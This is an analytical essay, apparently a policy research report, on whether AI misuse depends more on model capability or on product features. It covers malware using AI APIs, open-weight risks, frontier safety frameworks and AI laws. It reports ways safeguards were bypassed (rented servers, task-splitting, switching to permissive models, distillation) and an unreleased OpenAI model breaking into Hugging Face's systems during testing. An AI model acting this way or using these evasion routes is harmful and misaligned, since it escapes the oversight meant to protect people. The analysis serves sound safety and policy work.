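Malware inside a victim's network often needs a way to receive commands and send back what it finds. Contact with an unfamiliar server may alert the victim's security staff, so attackers like to hide this traffic in a well-known service. Microsoft's *SesameOp* (2025) describes spies who used OpenAI's Assistants API, an interface for building custom assistants, as a message relay. Microsoft discovered the malware in July 2025, after the attackers had been in the network for several months. OpenAI disabled the account and found that it had made only limited API calls. The malware never used a model to generate anything, so it would have worked equally well however weak OpenAI's models were.

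Other malware does call a model while it runs. Google Threat Intelligence Group reported in November 2025 that APT28, a Russian state hacking group, had used such a program against Ukraine. The program prompted an open-weight Qwen model, hosted on Hugging Face, to generate short commands for gathering documents and system information. This was the first time Google had seen malware query a language model in a live operation. Malware developers normally write these commands in advance, and the attackers could easily have done so themselves.

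An experimental program called PROMPTFLUX asked Gemini to rewrite its code so that antivirus software would miss it. Its author set it to call the newest version of a small Gemini model. Google says this kept the malware working after older versions were retired, a purpose that doesn't require a more capable model. PROMPTFLUX could not yet break into a device. A later program, HONESTCUE, asked Gemini for pieces of code that looked harmless out of context. Training the model to refuse more often would do little against such requests unless it also refused many ordinary programmers.

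Shared chat links are closer to the Grok case, because the abuser benefits from an address that people trust. In December 2025, criminals got chatbots to present harmful instructions as a fix for a common computer problem, then made the conversations public and bought advertisements that led to them. People who followed the advice installed software that steals personal data. Google Threat Intelligence Group found these pages on ChatGPT, Copilot, DeepSeek, Gemini and Grok. The criminals used five services, which suggests that they cared more about the sharing feature than about having the best model. Google doesn't say how many people followed the advice.

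AI website builders offer both a model and hosting. COINBAIT, a set of fake web pages that imitated a cryptocurrency exchange to steal logins, was probably built with one of them, Lovable. It also loaded its images from Lovable, and Google thinks security filters were less likely to block it because the host was trusted. The model's ability mattered more here than in the other infrastructure cases, because the site was fairly complex software.

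| Case | With a weaker model | With a different product |
|---|---|---|
| SesameOp | No change | OpenAI could look for accounts that store messages but never use a model |
| APT28's program | Little change, as long as the model can write short commands | The program loses its source of commands if the host cancels its access |
| Shared chats | Little change | Without public links, the criminals need another trusted page |
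| COINBAIT | More work by hand, or a less convincing site | The builder could check for imitated brands before a site goes live |

These product changes might prevent less harm than the table suggests. The SesameOp attackers could have hidden their messages in an ordinary cloud service, and APT28 could have run Qwen on its own server because the weights are public. Criminals also built fake login pages long before AI could. In these cases, the AI companies supplied something useful but easy to replace. Someone who loses access to Grok on X can find another image editor, but not one that automatically shows the result to the victim's friends. A product change therefore probably prevents more harm when the product controls something scarce, such as an audience.

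### From fake photos to weapons

The Grok and infrastructure cases support the claim that capability hardly matters, but only for abuses where many models can easily do the technical task and the hard part is reaching people, gaining their trust or staying hidden.

Weapons development depends more on the model's ability because expertise is one of its main obstacles. A better model might help someone solve a laboratory problem, but a public reply button doesn't. Anthropic's regional block failed to stop one scientist, but its classifiers kept the scientist's sensitive biology work on its weakest models, which the company says made a large difference.

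An abuse depends on the model's ability when the abuser lacks a skill that the model can supply, regardless of how serious the harm is. SesameOp served a long espionage operation, yet the model contributed nothing. Many hackers evidently do lack such skills. Google found that Xanthorox, a criminal service advertised as a custom AI for hacking, actually ran on Gemini and other commercial products, and says such sellers struggle to develop their own models. Convenience may partly explain the choice of commercial models, but their quality probably mattered too.

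Which abuses depend mainly on the product can also change as models improve. Editing a photo convincingly once took skill, and the harm on X became possible at that scale only after image models had made it easy. If future models make some steps of weapons work equally easy, sign-up checks and filters will matter more for those steps, because the shortage of experts will no longer limit how many people can attempt them. People would still need physical materials and laboratory practice, which neither a chatbot nor its product design can supply. The Grok case is therefore a poor guide to how dangerous a model is for weapons development today, but it is a reasonable warning about releasing any dangerous ability through a product that makes it effortless to use.

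## Do model capability and open release matter more than product features?

The abuse on X depended mostly on the product, whereas help with weapons depends more on what the model can do. Product design would matter less in both cases if developers could train a model to refuse every harmful use. Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI safety is not a model property* that developers can't do this for most kinds of misuse.

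### The argument from context

Their argument has three steps:

1. Whether a use of AI is harmful usually depends on its context.
2. The model usually lacks that context, because the abuser decides what to tell it.
3. A model that can't tell harmful requests from harmless ones must either refuse both or answer both.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor conclude in "AI Safety Is Not a Model Property" that the main defences against misuse must be outside the model. A phishing email, for example, may warn of a deadline and ask the reader to click a link. The harmful part is the website behind the link, which the model never sees, so a model that refused to write such emails would also have to refuse ordinary marketing emails. A propagandist can likewise ask a model for accurate news summaries and add the misleading framing later.

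Narayanan and Kapoor make an exception for AI-generated child sexual abuse material, which is harmful however it is used, so a model can refuse to produce it without any context. They put memorised copyrighted text in the same category. They originally included intimate images made without consent, but withdrew that example because a model can't determine whether the person consented. They still think it is reasonable for developers to block all nudes, since that inconveniences honest users much less than blocking all emails.

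This correction narrows the argument: if refusing harmful and harmless requests alike is sometimes justified, the third step doesn't rule out safeguards in the model, but only gives a reason against them where legitimate uses are common and valuable. Cullen O'Keefe (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replied that some interventions belong in the model and others in the surrounding system or the setting where people use it. Since Narayanan and Kapoor never called safety training useless, the two sides mainly disagree about how often it is the right approach.

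In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor still argued for their main conclusion that the primary defences must be where the attacks happen, such as in email filters and web browsers, although trained refusals can slow down casual abusers. They also reject giving the model much more information about its users, because that would break the security principle that software should have access only to what it needs, and would create new ways to steal personal data.

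The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, written after Mythos appeared, concedes that restricting access to advanced models might help in the short run. But it says open-weight models are only months behind, and it favors using that time to strengthen hospitals, power grids and other weak targets.

An AI company can supply some of the missing context without changing the model. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) proposes that only verified users receive answers that have both harmful and harmless uses. Anthropic also favours this approach for advanced biology, because it found that a classifier can't reliably identify a user's intent in highly technical work.

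Agents also weaken the second step, because a hosted agent reads the results of its own actions. An agent moving through a company's network has much more evidence of the intrusion than a model asked for one email has of a fraud. Attackers can still hide their purpose by splitting the work into small tasks, as an espionage group did in a case Anthropic disclosed in November 2025.

All of this concerns where defences work best, not what makes misuse worse. Misuse of a more capable model may do far more damage, even if nobody can build a model that is impossible to misuse. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves want testers to track what the newest models let attackers do, so that defenders can prepare.

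### What capability makes possible

A model's capability limits both how likely misuse is to succeed and how much harm each success can do. A free tier or a higher rate limit won't let a user get a working exploit from a model that can't write one.

The number of software flaws that AI has found shows how fast this limit is rising. According to IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, an AI model first discovered a previously unknown flaw in 2024, and reported discoveries stayed in the single or double digits through most of 2025. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, found more than 500, and Anthropic says Mythos has found thousands of serious ones. MP-IDSA's *The Making of a Mythos* compares the two models on the Firefox browser. Mythos found 271 flaws with no guidance after the first instruction, while Opus 4.6 found 22 in a similar study and needed human steering.

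The twelvefold difference suggests that two models a few months apart can perform very differently on one task. It doesn't mean twelve times as many attacks, because defenders ran these searches and could report the flaws for repair.

Long attacks can turn a gradual improvement into something close to a threshold. If an attack has n steps and the model gets each one right with probability q, independently of the others, the chance of completing it is

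**P = qⁿ**

Take an attack of 32 steps:

| Success per step | Chance of completing one attempt | Chance of at least one success in 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | About 1 in 4 billion | Still almost zero |
| 90% | 3.4% | 97% |
| 99% | 72% | Almost certain |

With the weakest model, even a million attempts would have only about a 0.02% chance of producing a success, so the provider's limits on retries hardly matter. They matter most for the model in the middle row, where repetition makes an unlikely success nearly certain. The strongest model usually succeeds on its first attempt, before a limit on retries can apply. Real agents can notice and correct their mistakes, so real thresholds are less sharp than these.

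The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) writes in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), published on 1 December, that progress in frontier models changes the risk for all organisations. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that two models have solved the hardest hacking simulation built by AISI, the UK government's AI testing body, without a deliberately planted flaw to find. Solving a simulation is not the same as attacking a defended company, but changing an older model's price or sign-up page would not have produced this result.

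### The avian influenza researcher

The best real case of a capability limit is the scientist whom Anthropic's classifiers kept on its weakest models. The scientist studied highly pathogenic avian influenza. According to Anthropic, the research was dual-use. It might help health authorities recognise a dangerous natural strain early, but it could also lead to a laboratory accident or produce knowledge that someone might misuse. Anthropic doesn't claim that the scientist intended harm.

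The scientist got around the regional block with rented servers in the United States and signed up through a privacy-focused email service. The models still available for the work, Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, had lighter safeguards because Anthropic's tests had found models of that generation well short of being able to meaningfully help an expert do dangerous research. Anthropic can't give the same assurance about its current models.

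Anthropic judged that these models gave mainly clerical help and that a more capable one would have helped substantially more. This is plausible but hard to check, because nobody ran the same project with a stronger model. Anthropic also has an interest in reporting that its safeguards worked, and it can't see whether the scientist used other companies' models at the same time.

In another of Anthropic's biology cases, a customer of an unauthorised reseller used Claude Opus 5 to draft an entire grant application for a different dual-use project in about an hour, including the hypothesis and the statistical plan. The classifiers allowed it because the project's stated aim was to weaken a pathogen. The tasks differed too much to compare the models directly, but the case shows how much of a scientist's desk work a strong model can do when the user isn't restricted to a weaker one.

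In the influenza case, the effect of a product feature depended on model capability. The classifiers helped because the models the scientist could still use were much weaker. If Haiku had been as good at biology as Opus, the same classifiers would have achieved little.

### Models without an account

People who download a model's weights need no account with its developer. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) explain in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that these users can switch off any filter that comes with the model and train away its refusals, and that the developer can't see what they do with their copies or recall them. OpenAI withdrew a faulty update to GPT-4o in April 2025, but it couldn't do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people download more than 3 million times a month.

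In a pilot by the counter-terrorism organisation Tech Against Terrorism, reported in July 2026, two open-weight models modified by outsiders to remove their safety training complied with 89% and 100% of requests for help with terrorism. The pilot graded nearly 2,500 answers from 27 models. Each model got one question at a time, with no jailbreak and no second try. Across all the models, 57% of answers were full refusals, and around a third gave real help beyond what an ordinary search would find.

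Two modified models are a small sample, and compliance doesn't guarantee correct or useful help. Removing refusals can also make a model less capable. Still, an abuser who downloads a modified version has little need to search for wording that gets past refusals. Falcon3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi, ranked among the safest alongside Claude, so the pilot doesn't show that open-weight models are always less safe as released. Unlike with Claude, though, a user can permanently remove Falcon3's refusals.

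The pilot also supports Narayanan and Kapoor's second step. The models had no way to check the reason given for a request, and when the testers changed only that reason, from causing harm to doing research, compliance rose from 17% to 42%.

The harm an open release adds, which Narayanan and Kapoor call its marginal risk, depends on what abusers could already use. In 2024, they and a larger group found that open models added little risk in automated searches for software flaws but a substantial amount in making intimate images without consent. Consistent with the finding on images, Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have since become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. The finding on software flaws predates the 2026 jump in models' ability to find them and may no longer hold.

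Companies that host open-weight models can restore some product controls. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 in July 2026. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, far too many for a home computer, so most people will need a hosting company to run it. That company can require accounts, keep logs and ban users. But a host in a permissive country may do none of this, and a well-funded group can buy its own machines.

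Open weights also help people defend against cyberattacks. Hugging Face's *AI and the Future of Cybersecurity* argues that they give defenders the same class of tools that attackers can get, instead of leaving them with a few rich organisations. Hugging Face has a stake in this argument because it hosts open models, but the point is sound. A hospital, for example, can test its own systems with an open-weight model without sending sensitive data to anyone. Whether defenders benefit more than attackers depends partly on how quickly defenders can fix the vulnerabilities they find.

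### Cheap models and resold access

The NCSC's account of attacks in autumn 2026 shows most clearly how these routes combine. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the agency had seen a marked increase in AI-assisted attacks since September. The NCSC linked the lower cost of these attacks to widely available hacking frameworks, used with either "cheap, capable open models" or illegally resold API access. The frameworks are agent scaffolding that security professionals built to test their own defences.

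According to the NCSC, none of the weaknesses the attackers exploited were new, and the tools their agents used gave them no abilities beyond those of a typical attacker. AI made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. In the formula, this rise came mainly from the number of attempts. A week later, the NCSC warned of a major step in capability, describing what the strongest models could do in tests. Both statements can be true, since most attackers in the autumn may not have been using the strongest models.

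The agency published no breakdown between open models and resold access, so its statement doesn't show which matters more. But the trade in resold access continues, even though resellers charge money and may cheat buyers, while many open-weight models are free to download. Some attackers evidently think closed models are worth the expense and risk, either because they perform better or because the buyer doesn't have to run them.

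### How far behind are open-weight models?

The best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by months, but the gap varies by task. Casper and colleagues cite estimates of 6 to 12 months, based on work from 2024 and 2025. Narayanan and Kapoor's 2026 figure of "at most a few months" compares the frontier with all publicly available models, including those accessible only through an API, so it doesn't measure the open-weight lag alone.

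In July 2026, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested Kimi K3 on a simulated 32-step attack. It reached step 17 on average, while the most capable American systems reached step 28.5. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from trying to write exploits. The test covered only one kind of attack. Kimi K3 got about 60% as far as the American systems, but it may have less than 60% of their skill because later steps may be harder.

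Open-weight models can beat leading closed models on narrower tasks. SC Media UK reports that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu, beat Claude Opus and GPT-5.5 at detecting a common type of flaw that lets website users open records belonging to someone else. Scaffolding can also compensate for a weaker model. The SANS Institute, a security training organisation, describes research from April 2026 in which a mid-range open-weight model with a purpose-built team of agents found ten unknown flaws in Google Chrome. The institute takes this as evidence that such work does not need one exceptional model. To measure how much the scaffolding closed the gap, researchers would also have to test the same agents with a leading closed model.

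A lag of a few months can still matter a great deal when model capability is rising quickly. Opus 4.6 came out only about two months before Mythos found 271 flaws in Firefox. Restricting the stronger model gives defenders time to repair the flaws it has found, leaving fewer for attackers to find later with an open-weight model, but if defenders don't use that time, the restriction merely postpones the harm.

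### Prevented or moved?

According to Anthropic, Zhipu wanted training data on hacking as it prepared to release GLM 5.3. It gave up on copying Fable's hacking ability and switched to less protected models, including another American company's top model. Its researchers made puzzles from public records of known flaws, had that company's model solve them, and used Opus 4.6 mainly to grade the answers.

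Fable's safeguards kept Zhipu from copying much of the model's hacking skill but didn't stop the project. Anthropic doesn't say how good GLM 5.3 became at hacking, or how much better it would have been with Fable's answers, so outsiders can't tell how much harm the safeguards prevented.

The danger may also grow after such a move. A model trained on Claude's answers doesn't inherit Claude's safeguards. Anthropic found in its own research that this kind of training, called distillation, can help a model gain dangerous abilities in biology or hacking even when the copied answers contain little about either. Zhipu released GLM-5.2 with open weights. If it also releases the weights of a model that has copied hacking skills, anyone can download that model, including people whom Anthropic and its competitors have banned.

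A simple calculation separates harm that a safeguard prevents from harm that it moves:

**harm prevented = h − s × h′**

Here h is the harm that a group of abusers would do with the original model, s is the share of them who switch to another model after the safeguard blocks them, and h′ is the harm the whole group would do with that other model. The rest are assumed to give up. Suppose 100 abusers would each do $10,000 of damage, and 80 of them switch:

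| What the other model allows | Damage after the switch | Damage prevented |
|---|---|---|
| $2,000 each, because it is much weaker | $160,000 | 84% |
| $10,000 each, because it is equally good | $800,000 | 20% |
| $13,000 each, because nobody monitors it and they can continue for longer | $1,040,000 | −4% |

In the last row, the safeguard slightly increases harm. This requires fairly special conditions, because the abusers who switch must do enough extra damage to outweigh the harm avoided when others give up.

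Moving an abuser to a weaker model is most useful when that model can't do the task. Much of the influenza research, for example, was beyond Sonnet 4. It is much less useful against simple scams that almost any model can support. It can also help if the weaker model is slower, makes more mistakes or needs more supervision, because the abuser then reaches fewer targets. If the weaker model is from the same provider, investigators can still see what the abuser is doing. Anthropic could study the influenza case in detail because the scientist stayed on its service.

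Zhipu's move was closer to a sideways step, at least for solving the puzzles. The research platform's developers made a similar sideways step by using a competitor's more permissive model for requests that Claude refused. In such cases the benefit of one company's safeguards depends on its competitors. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* finds the strongest biology safeguards in a few closed models, and likewise warns that they provide little practical security if capable, permissive open-weight models are free.

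Some abusers combine hosted models with models on private networks. A military researcher in China used Claude to build software that ranked air defence sites for attack, and connected the software to a model running on an internal network. Anthropic banned the linked accounts, but it had no control over the internal model or any code the researcher had already saved.

### Competing or multiplying

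Capability and product features mostly multiply each other. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a better model makes misuse five times as harmful and looser product rules make it four times as harmful:

| | Strict product rules | Loose product rules |
|---|---|---|
| **Weaker model** | $1 million | $4 million |
| **Stronger model** | $5 million | $20 million |

Together, the two changes add $19 million. If the better model comes first, it adds $4 million and the looser rules add $15 million. If the rules change first, they add $3 million and the model adds $16 million. The model's share of the increase is therefore 21% or 84%, depending only on which change comes first. Murray and colleagues use logarithms, which give a single figure of 54%, but this is a convention for dividing the credit and doesn't predict what would happen if a company reversed one of the changes.

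The two explanations do compete in some cases. Good scaffolding can take the place of a stronger model, as it did in the Chrome research, so the combined effect of both may be smaller than multiplying their separate effects would suggest. Model capability did not increase the harm in SesameOp, because the attackers never used a model's answers. If no available model can complete a task, easier access to models does not increase the harm from that task.

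Open release removes all of the developer's product controls at once. The harm an abuser can do by running the model privately then depends on the model's capability, the abuser's skill and money, and the intended victims' defences. An open-weight model that can do little harm doesn't need account checks, but if a future open-weight model can complete an attack that only the best closed models can today, its developer won't be able to add them after release.

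## Do frontier safety frameworks already take product features into account?

A company that hosts its own model, unlike the developer of an open-weight model, can keep changing the product months after testing the model, for instance by adding a tool, allowing fine-tuning or raising a limit. Whether it then reassesses the risk depends largely on its frontier safety framework and, increasingly, on the law.

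Under most frameworks, a company first tests how close a model is to a capability threshold, such as being able to help an amateur make a biological weapon, and adds safeguards if the model reaches it. Companies generally take some product features into account when they run these tests and choose safeguards. They differ more on whether a new feature is a reason to reassess an existing model.

### Anthropic reassesses when the model changes

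Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on 2 December. Two of its four thresholds concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns AI systems that might sabotage the organisations relying on them, and one concerns the automation of research.

For known chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe "via their usage of product surfaces or via theft of model weights". Developers can't make that argument properly without looking at their products. A safeguard that fails once in 10,000 attempts might be reassuring if each account could make only 20 attempts, but a single batch file of 100,000 requests would get about ten harmful answers.

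However, a change to a product doesn't require Anthropic to revisit the argument straight away. Anthropic has to publish an analysis between its regular Risk Reports only if it publicly releases a significantly more capable model, or if a model in use inside the company is found to pose significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than earlier models did. Opening an existing model to fine-tuning or adding it to a free tier doesn't meet either condition. A powerful new tool might arguably make an old model "more capable", but the policy doesn't address that case.

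Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on all its public models every three to six months, so the next one should cover an important change. But each report describes the situation on a date up to 30 days before publication, and the next report may come six months later. A feature launched just after that date could therefore be in use for about seven months before Anthropic had to account for it in a published report.

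The policy is stricter about loosening a safeguard than about adding a feature. Once a Risk Report has described a safeguard, Anthropic promises either to keep to the description or to track and report noteworthy changes, usually in the next report. It also says it should try hard to ensure that lasting changes don't significantly increase risk. These commitments cover safeguards like the biology classifier that Anthropic relaxed in August. They would cover a rate limit only if a report had described it as a safeguard; otherwise, Anthropic could raise the limit without reporting it.

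An earlier version, in effect from October 2024, had a broader trigger. It required Anthropic to run a comprehensive assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute (a measure of how much training went into a model) or after six months of accumulated improvements made after training. Depending on how Anthropic counted those improvements, the six-month rule could have required an assessment of an older model that had become more useful through better scaffolding.

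The current policy gives more attention to internal use than to cloud partners, and warns that internal tools can be less restricted than public products. A designated Responsible Scaling Officer reviews major contracts, including deployment partnerships, but the policy doesn't call for a separate assessment of each cloud company that sells Claude.

None of the four thresholds concerns cyberattacks, although most of the experiments on agent tools do. Anthropic covers cyberattacks and harmful manipulation in a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, published in December 2025. The company addresses less-than-catastrophic harms mainly through its Usage Policy, so the Responsible Scaling Policy would not cover a product change that doubled romance scams.

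### OpenAI names features as a reason to reassess

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, dated 15 April 2025, tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It covers any new or updated deployment that might reach a capability threshold whose risks OpenAI's existing safeguards don't address. One of its examples is a significant change in how OpenAI offers an existing model, such as enabling fine-tuning, releasing the weights or adding major features. The change counts if it means OpenAI's earlier reports on the model's capabilities or safeguards no longer reasonably apply.

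OpenAI thus accepts that a safety assessment can go out of date while the model stays the same. But OpenAI decides whether the earlier reports still apply. Its examples don't include a lower price, a free tier or a higher rate limit. Those could count as changes in deployment conditions, but a company that wanted to avoid a reassessment could easily argue that they don't.

OpenAI's tests can also hide the effect of a new feature. OpenAI tries to measure the most a skilled attacker could get from a model, so it uses the best scaffolding available and a version of the model that rarely refuses. This is a sensible way to find out whether a model can do something dangerous. But if the testers already used excellent scaffolding, selling the public a convenient coding agent wouldn't change the test result, even if thousands of novices could now do what only experts could do before. In the four-factor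 formula, the test mostly measures a well-equipped attacker's chance of success and doesn't measure how many people will try or how often.

OpenAI said on 18 August 2026 that it was rewriting this framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It had concluded that Astra, a model still in development, might have reached the framework's Critical level for cybersecurity, and another unreleased OpenAI model had broken into Hugging Face's systems during a test. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating under the existing framework, explaining that "with the right tools and access", Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human guidance at each step. The capability threshold therefore also assumes that the product around the model provides certain tools and access.

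On 28 May, OpenAI published a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, written for new laws in California and the EU (OpenAI, 2026). It sets risk tiers for harmful manipulation and loss of control as well as for hacking and weapons, and OpenAI calls the Preparedness Framework its foundation. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI must revise its report on a model if further training changes the model's capabilities or if new integrations increase the risk. For its most capable models, it must also consider at least every six months whether the report needs updating.

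### Google DeepMind and the comparison

Version 3 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) is also built around capability thresholds. Google tests models with scaffolding to judge the systems people are likely to build with them. When a model reaches a threshold, Google reviews a written case for its safety before a public launch. For models that could greatly speed up AI research, it extends this review to large-scale internal use.

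| | Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | Google DeepMind, version 3 (September 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the company assesses | Models, together with the safeguards around them | Models, agents and significant changes in deployment | Models, then the safety case for a launch |
| Tools and fine-tuning in tests | No fixed method; each Risk Report gives the evidence | Best available scaffolding; fine-tuning if OpenAI will release the weights | Scaffolding that resembles likely uses |
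| What prompts a new assessment | A more capable or riskier model; otherwise the regular report | A new model, a major new agent, or a change that outdates earlier reports | Mainly growth in capability |
| Internal use | Covered if a model poses significantly greater risks | Covered for significant agents | Covered for some large-scale uses |

Anthropic and OpenAI can apply different safeguards to different users and settings. Anthropic's policy allows trusted users to be exempted from classifiers, which is how Mythos can exist alongside Fable. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, sets out separate protections for research, internal deployment and external deployment.

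### What the laws require

GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that company frameworks like these served as a foundation for regulation in California, New York and the EU. The resulting rules differ a good deal in how they treat product features.

The EU goes furthest in taking product features into account. Its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, but Meta refused. Its safety and security chapter lists possible sources of severe risk beyond the model's own abilities, including its access to tools, how easily people can use it at high volume, how the company releases it and how many users it has. This list comes close to covering batch processing and free tiers, which neither Anthropic nor OpenAI names as a reason to reassess.

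Signatories must also plan lighter evaluations at suitable points over a model's life. They can define those points by the amount of training, or by changes in who has access or what the model can do. They must update their report to regulators if they have good reason to think their case for a model's safety no longer holds, and new tools are one possible reason. But the code sets no numerical threshold for acting, such as a doubling of users or a tenfold higher rate limit, so two signatories could make the same change and disagree about whether it matters.

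The European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate models itself, restrict their sale and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company that left an important feature out of its assessment might therefore have to explain the omission to a regulator.

California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, as well as a report when they release a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. Each developer's framework must explain how it decides when a modification is substantial. Fine-tuning by the developer could count as a substantial modification. A price cut could hardly count, and a new tool that leaves the weights unchanged is a borderline case. SB 53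 is stronger on internal use, requiring large developers to assess catastrophic risks from using their own models and regularly send summaries to the state's emergency services office.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Amendments brought it close to California's law, so it won't change much for a company that already has to decide what "substantially modified" means under that law.

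### A feature examined because a new model came out

Companies do sometimes publish findings about a single feature. In a February 2026 sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, quoted by NDTV, Anthropic wrote that in new tests both Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 were easier to misuse when they operated a computer through its graphical interface, clicking and typing. In some cases, the models knowingly gave small amounts of help to chemical weapons efforts.

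This finding concerns what the models are willing to do as well as what they can do. They refused less reliably in one setting than in others, so a company that tested them only in chat would have overestimated its safeguards. The quoted passage gives no rates, so it doesn't show how large the difference was.

Customers were already using Opus 4.5 when the finding about its computer use appeared in a report on its successor. Anthropic had promised such a report for every frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5 (Anthropic, 2026). If it had released no new model that winter, the public might have learned of the weakness later.

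OpenAI has published risk assessments in response to new features. In March 2025, ten months after releasing GPT-4o, it added image generation to the model and issued an addendum to the original system card. The addendum discussed the new risks, including those of editing photographs of real people. X's later experience with Grok suggests that OpenAI was right to review these risks separately.

Google made fine-tuning available for Gemini 3.8 Flash in November. If OpenAI had done the same for one of its models, the change would have been a possible reason to reassess under its framework. Anthropic would not have had to assess such a change until its next Risk Report, unless the change weakened a safeguard the company had already described.

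Companies also tend to launch features alongside new models, so it is hard to find one that clearly went unreviewed. For example, Anthropic relaxed its retention rule for Fable at about the same time it released Fable 5.1. In the new model's system card, Anthropic reported its cyber test results and updated its assessment of catastrophic risk. The release of a new card doesn't establish that Anthropic assessed the retention change, though a company may also review a feature without mentioning it in the card.

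### A missing surface and a changed verdict

Anthropic pays people to converse with its models and rate the answers for use in training, on platforms that were never on sale. From May 2025 to April 2026, its biological weapons classifiers did not run on these platforms, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. About 50,000 people had access and produced roughly 133 million exchanges. A setting intended for internal use had switched off both blocking and logging, so nobody could find the problem by searching the usual records.

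Outside vendors had vetted the workers, often without screening that could have stopped someone seeking to make a known biological weapon. Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message people had sent, and it flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from authorised attempts to break the safeguards. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse, though a few might have had both good and bad uses.

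Anthropic nevertheless raised its verdict on the risk its models had posed in February from "very low" to "low". ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post on the report's implications for security, identifies the risk category as known chemical and biological weapons. The models had not become more capable between the two verdicts, but Anthropic had learned that its February report had, in its own words, not considered these platforms "as a risk surface".

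The gap Anthropic disclosed is strong evidence that a framework built around models can overlook a deployment surface, and that the oversight can change the conclusion. It is weaker evidence of actual harm, since Anthropic found none. An AI reviewer could have missed something, but the conversations were mostly short, and Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk. Anthropic disclosed the gap partly so that others would look for similar ones, and The Next Web found no comparable disclosure from a rival, so the gap isn't a reason to think Anthropic is worse at this than its competitors.

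The August report discusses another safeguard whose strength depended on how customers accessed the model. Anthropic's protections against distillation applied only to Fable 5, and according to ai.rud.is, a bug weakened them on one access route. Testing the safeguard through a different route would not have revealed the weakness.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) separates internal from external use when it considers sabotage by a misaligned model. It treats catastrophic harm as less likely through outside customers than through Anthropic's own use, where models have more access to sensitive systems. The report thus assesses the risk of the same weights differently depending on where people use them, an approach that would also suit product features generally.

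### When the capability estimate is wrong

Capability thresholds work only if the company knows what its model can do. OpenAI was not monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face because it had underestimated the model's abilities, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). The incident happened during testing and involved no malicious customer, but the same mistake could leave a public product with too few safeguards.

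OpenAI's response depended partly on a product feature, tool use. From 7 August, it applied new monitoring to every use of Astra that involved tools. The monitors check each token and are meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes. They add roughly 20% to the computing needed. OpenAI also required the monitors for reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on models at least as capable as its Sol model.

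The tool rule is an unusually clear example of a safeguard that depends on both the model and what it can access. A company knows whether a model has access to tools but has to estimate its capability, so a company worried about underestimating its models could monitor all of them whenever they have internet access. But monitoring takes 20% extra computing, which is a lot to use on many models that couldn't do much damage.

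Companies can also move the thresholds. In May 2026, Anthropic changed its test for help with new biological weapons. The test used to be whether a model could "significantly help" the people concerned, and it is now whether the model could "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. The Next Web reports that Anthropic believes its models may give such people significant uplift but don't meet the new threshold. They might have met the old one. The change may be justified, since the new wording is closer to the danger that worries Anthropic most. But any safeguard or product restriction that depends on the threshold now starts later, without any change in the models or the products.

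### From agent tools to prices

Coverage of the main features is uneven.

| Feature | How companies and the EU code treat it |
|---|---|
| Agent tools and scaffolding | Part of capability tests; a possible reason to reassess at OpenAI and under the EU code |
| Fine-tuning | Named by OpenAI as a possible reason to reassess; not among Anthropic's reasons for an early analysis |
| Classifiers, monitoring and trusted access | Safeguards, which companies test and describe |
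| Data retention | A supporting safeguard |
| Batch processing and rate limits | Not named by Anthropic or among OpenAI's examples; the EU code counts use at high volume as a source of risk |
| Free tiers and prices | Not named by Anthropic or among OpenAI's examples; the EU code counts the number of users |

Data retention shows how a product feature can enter a framework as a safeguard. In its public safety roadmap, Anthropic set a goal of writing an internal report on how better retention policies could improve its safeguards. It had finished the report by 2 April 2026 and introduced its 30-day retention rule two months later. The report isn't public, so outsiders can't see whether Anthropic compared the benefit of better retention with that of other product changes.

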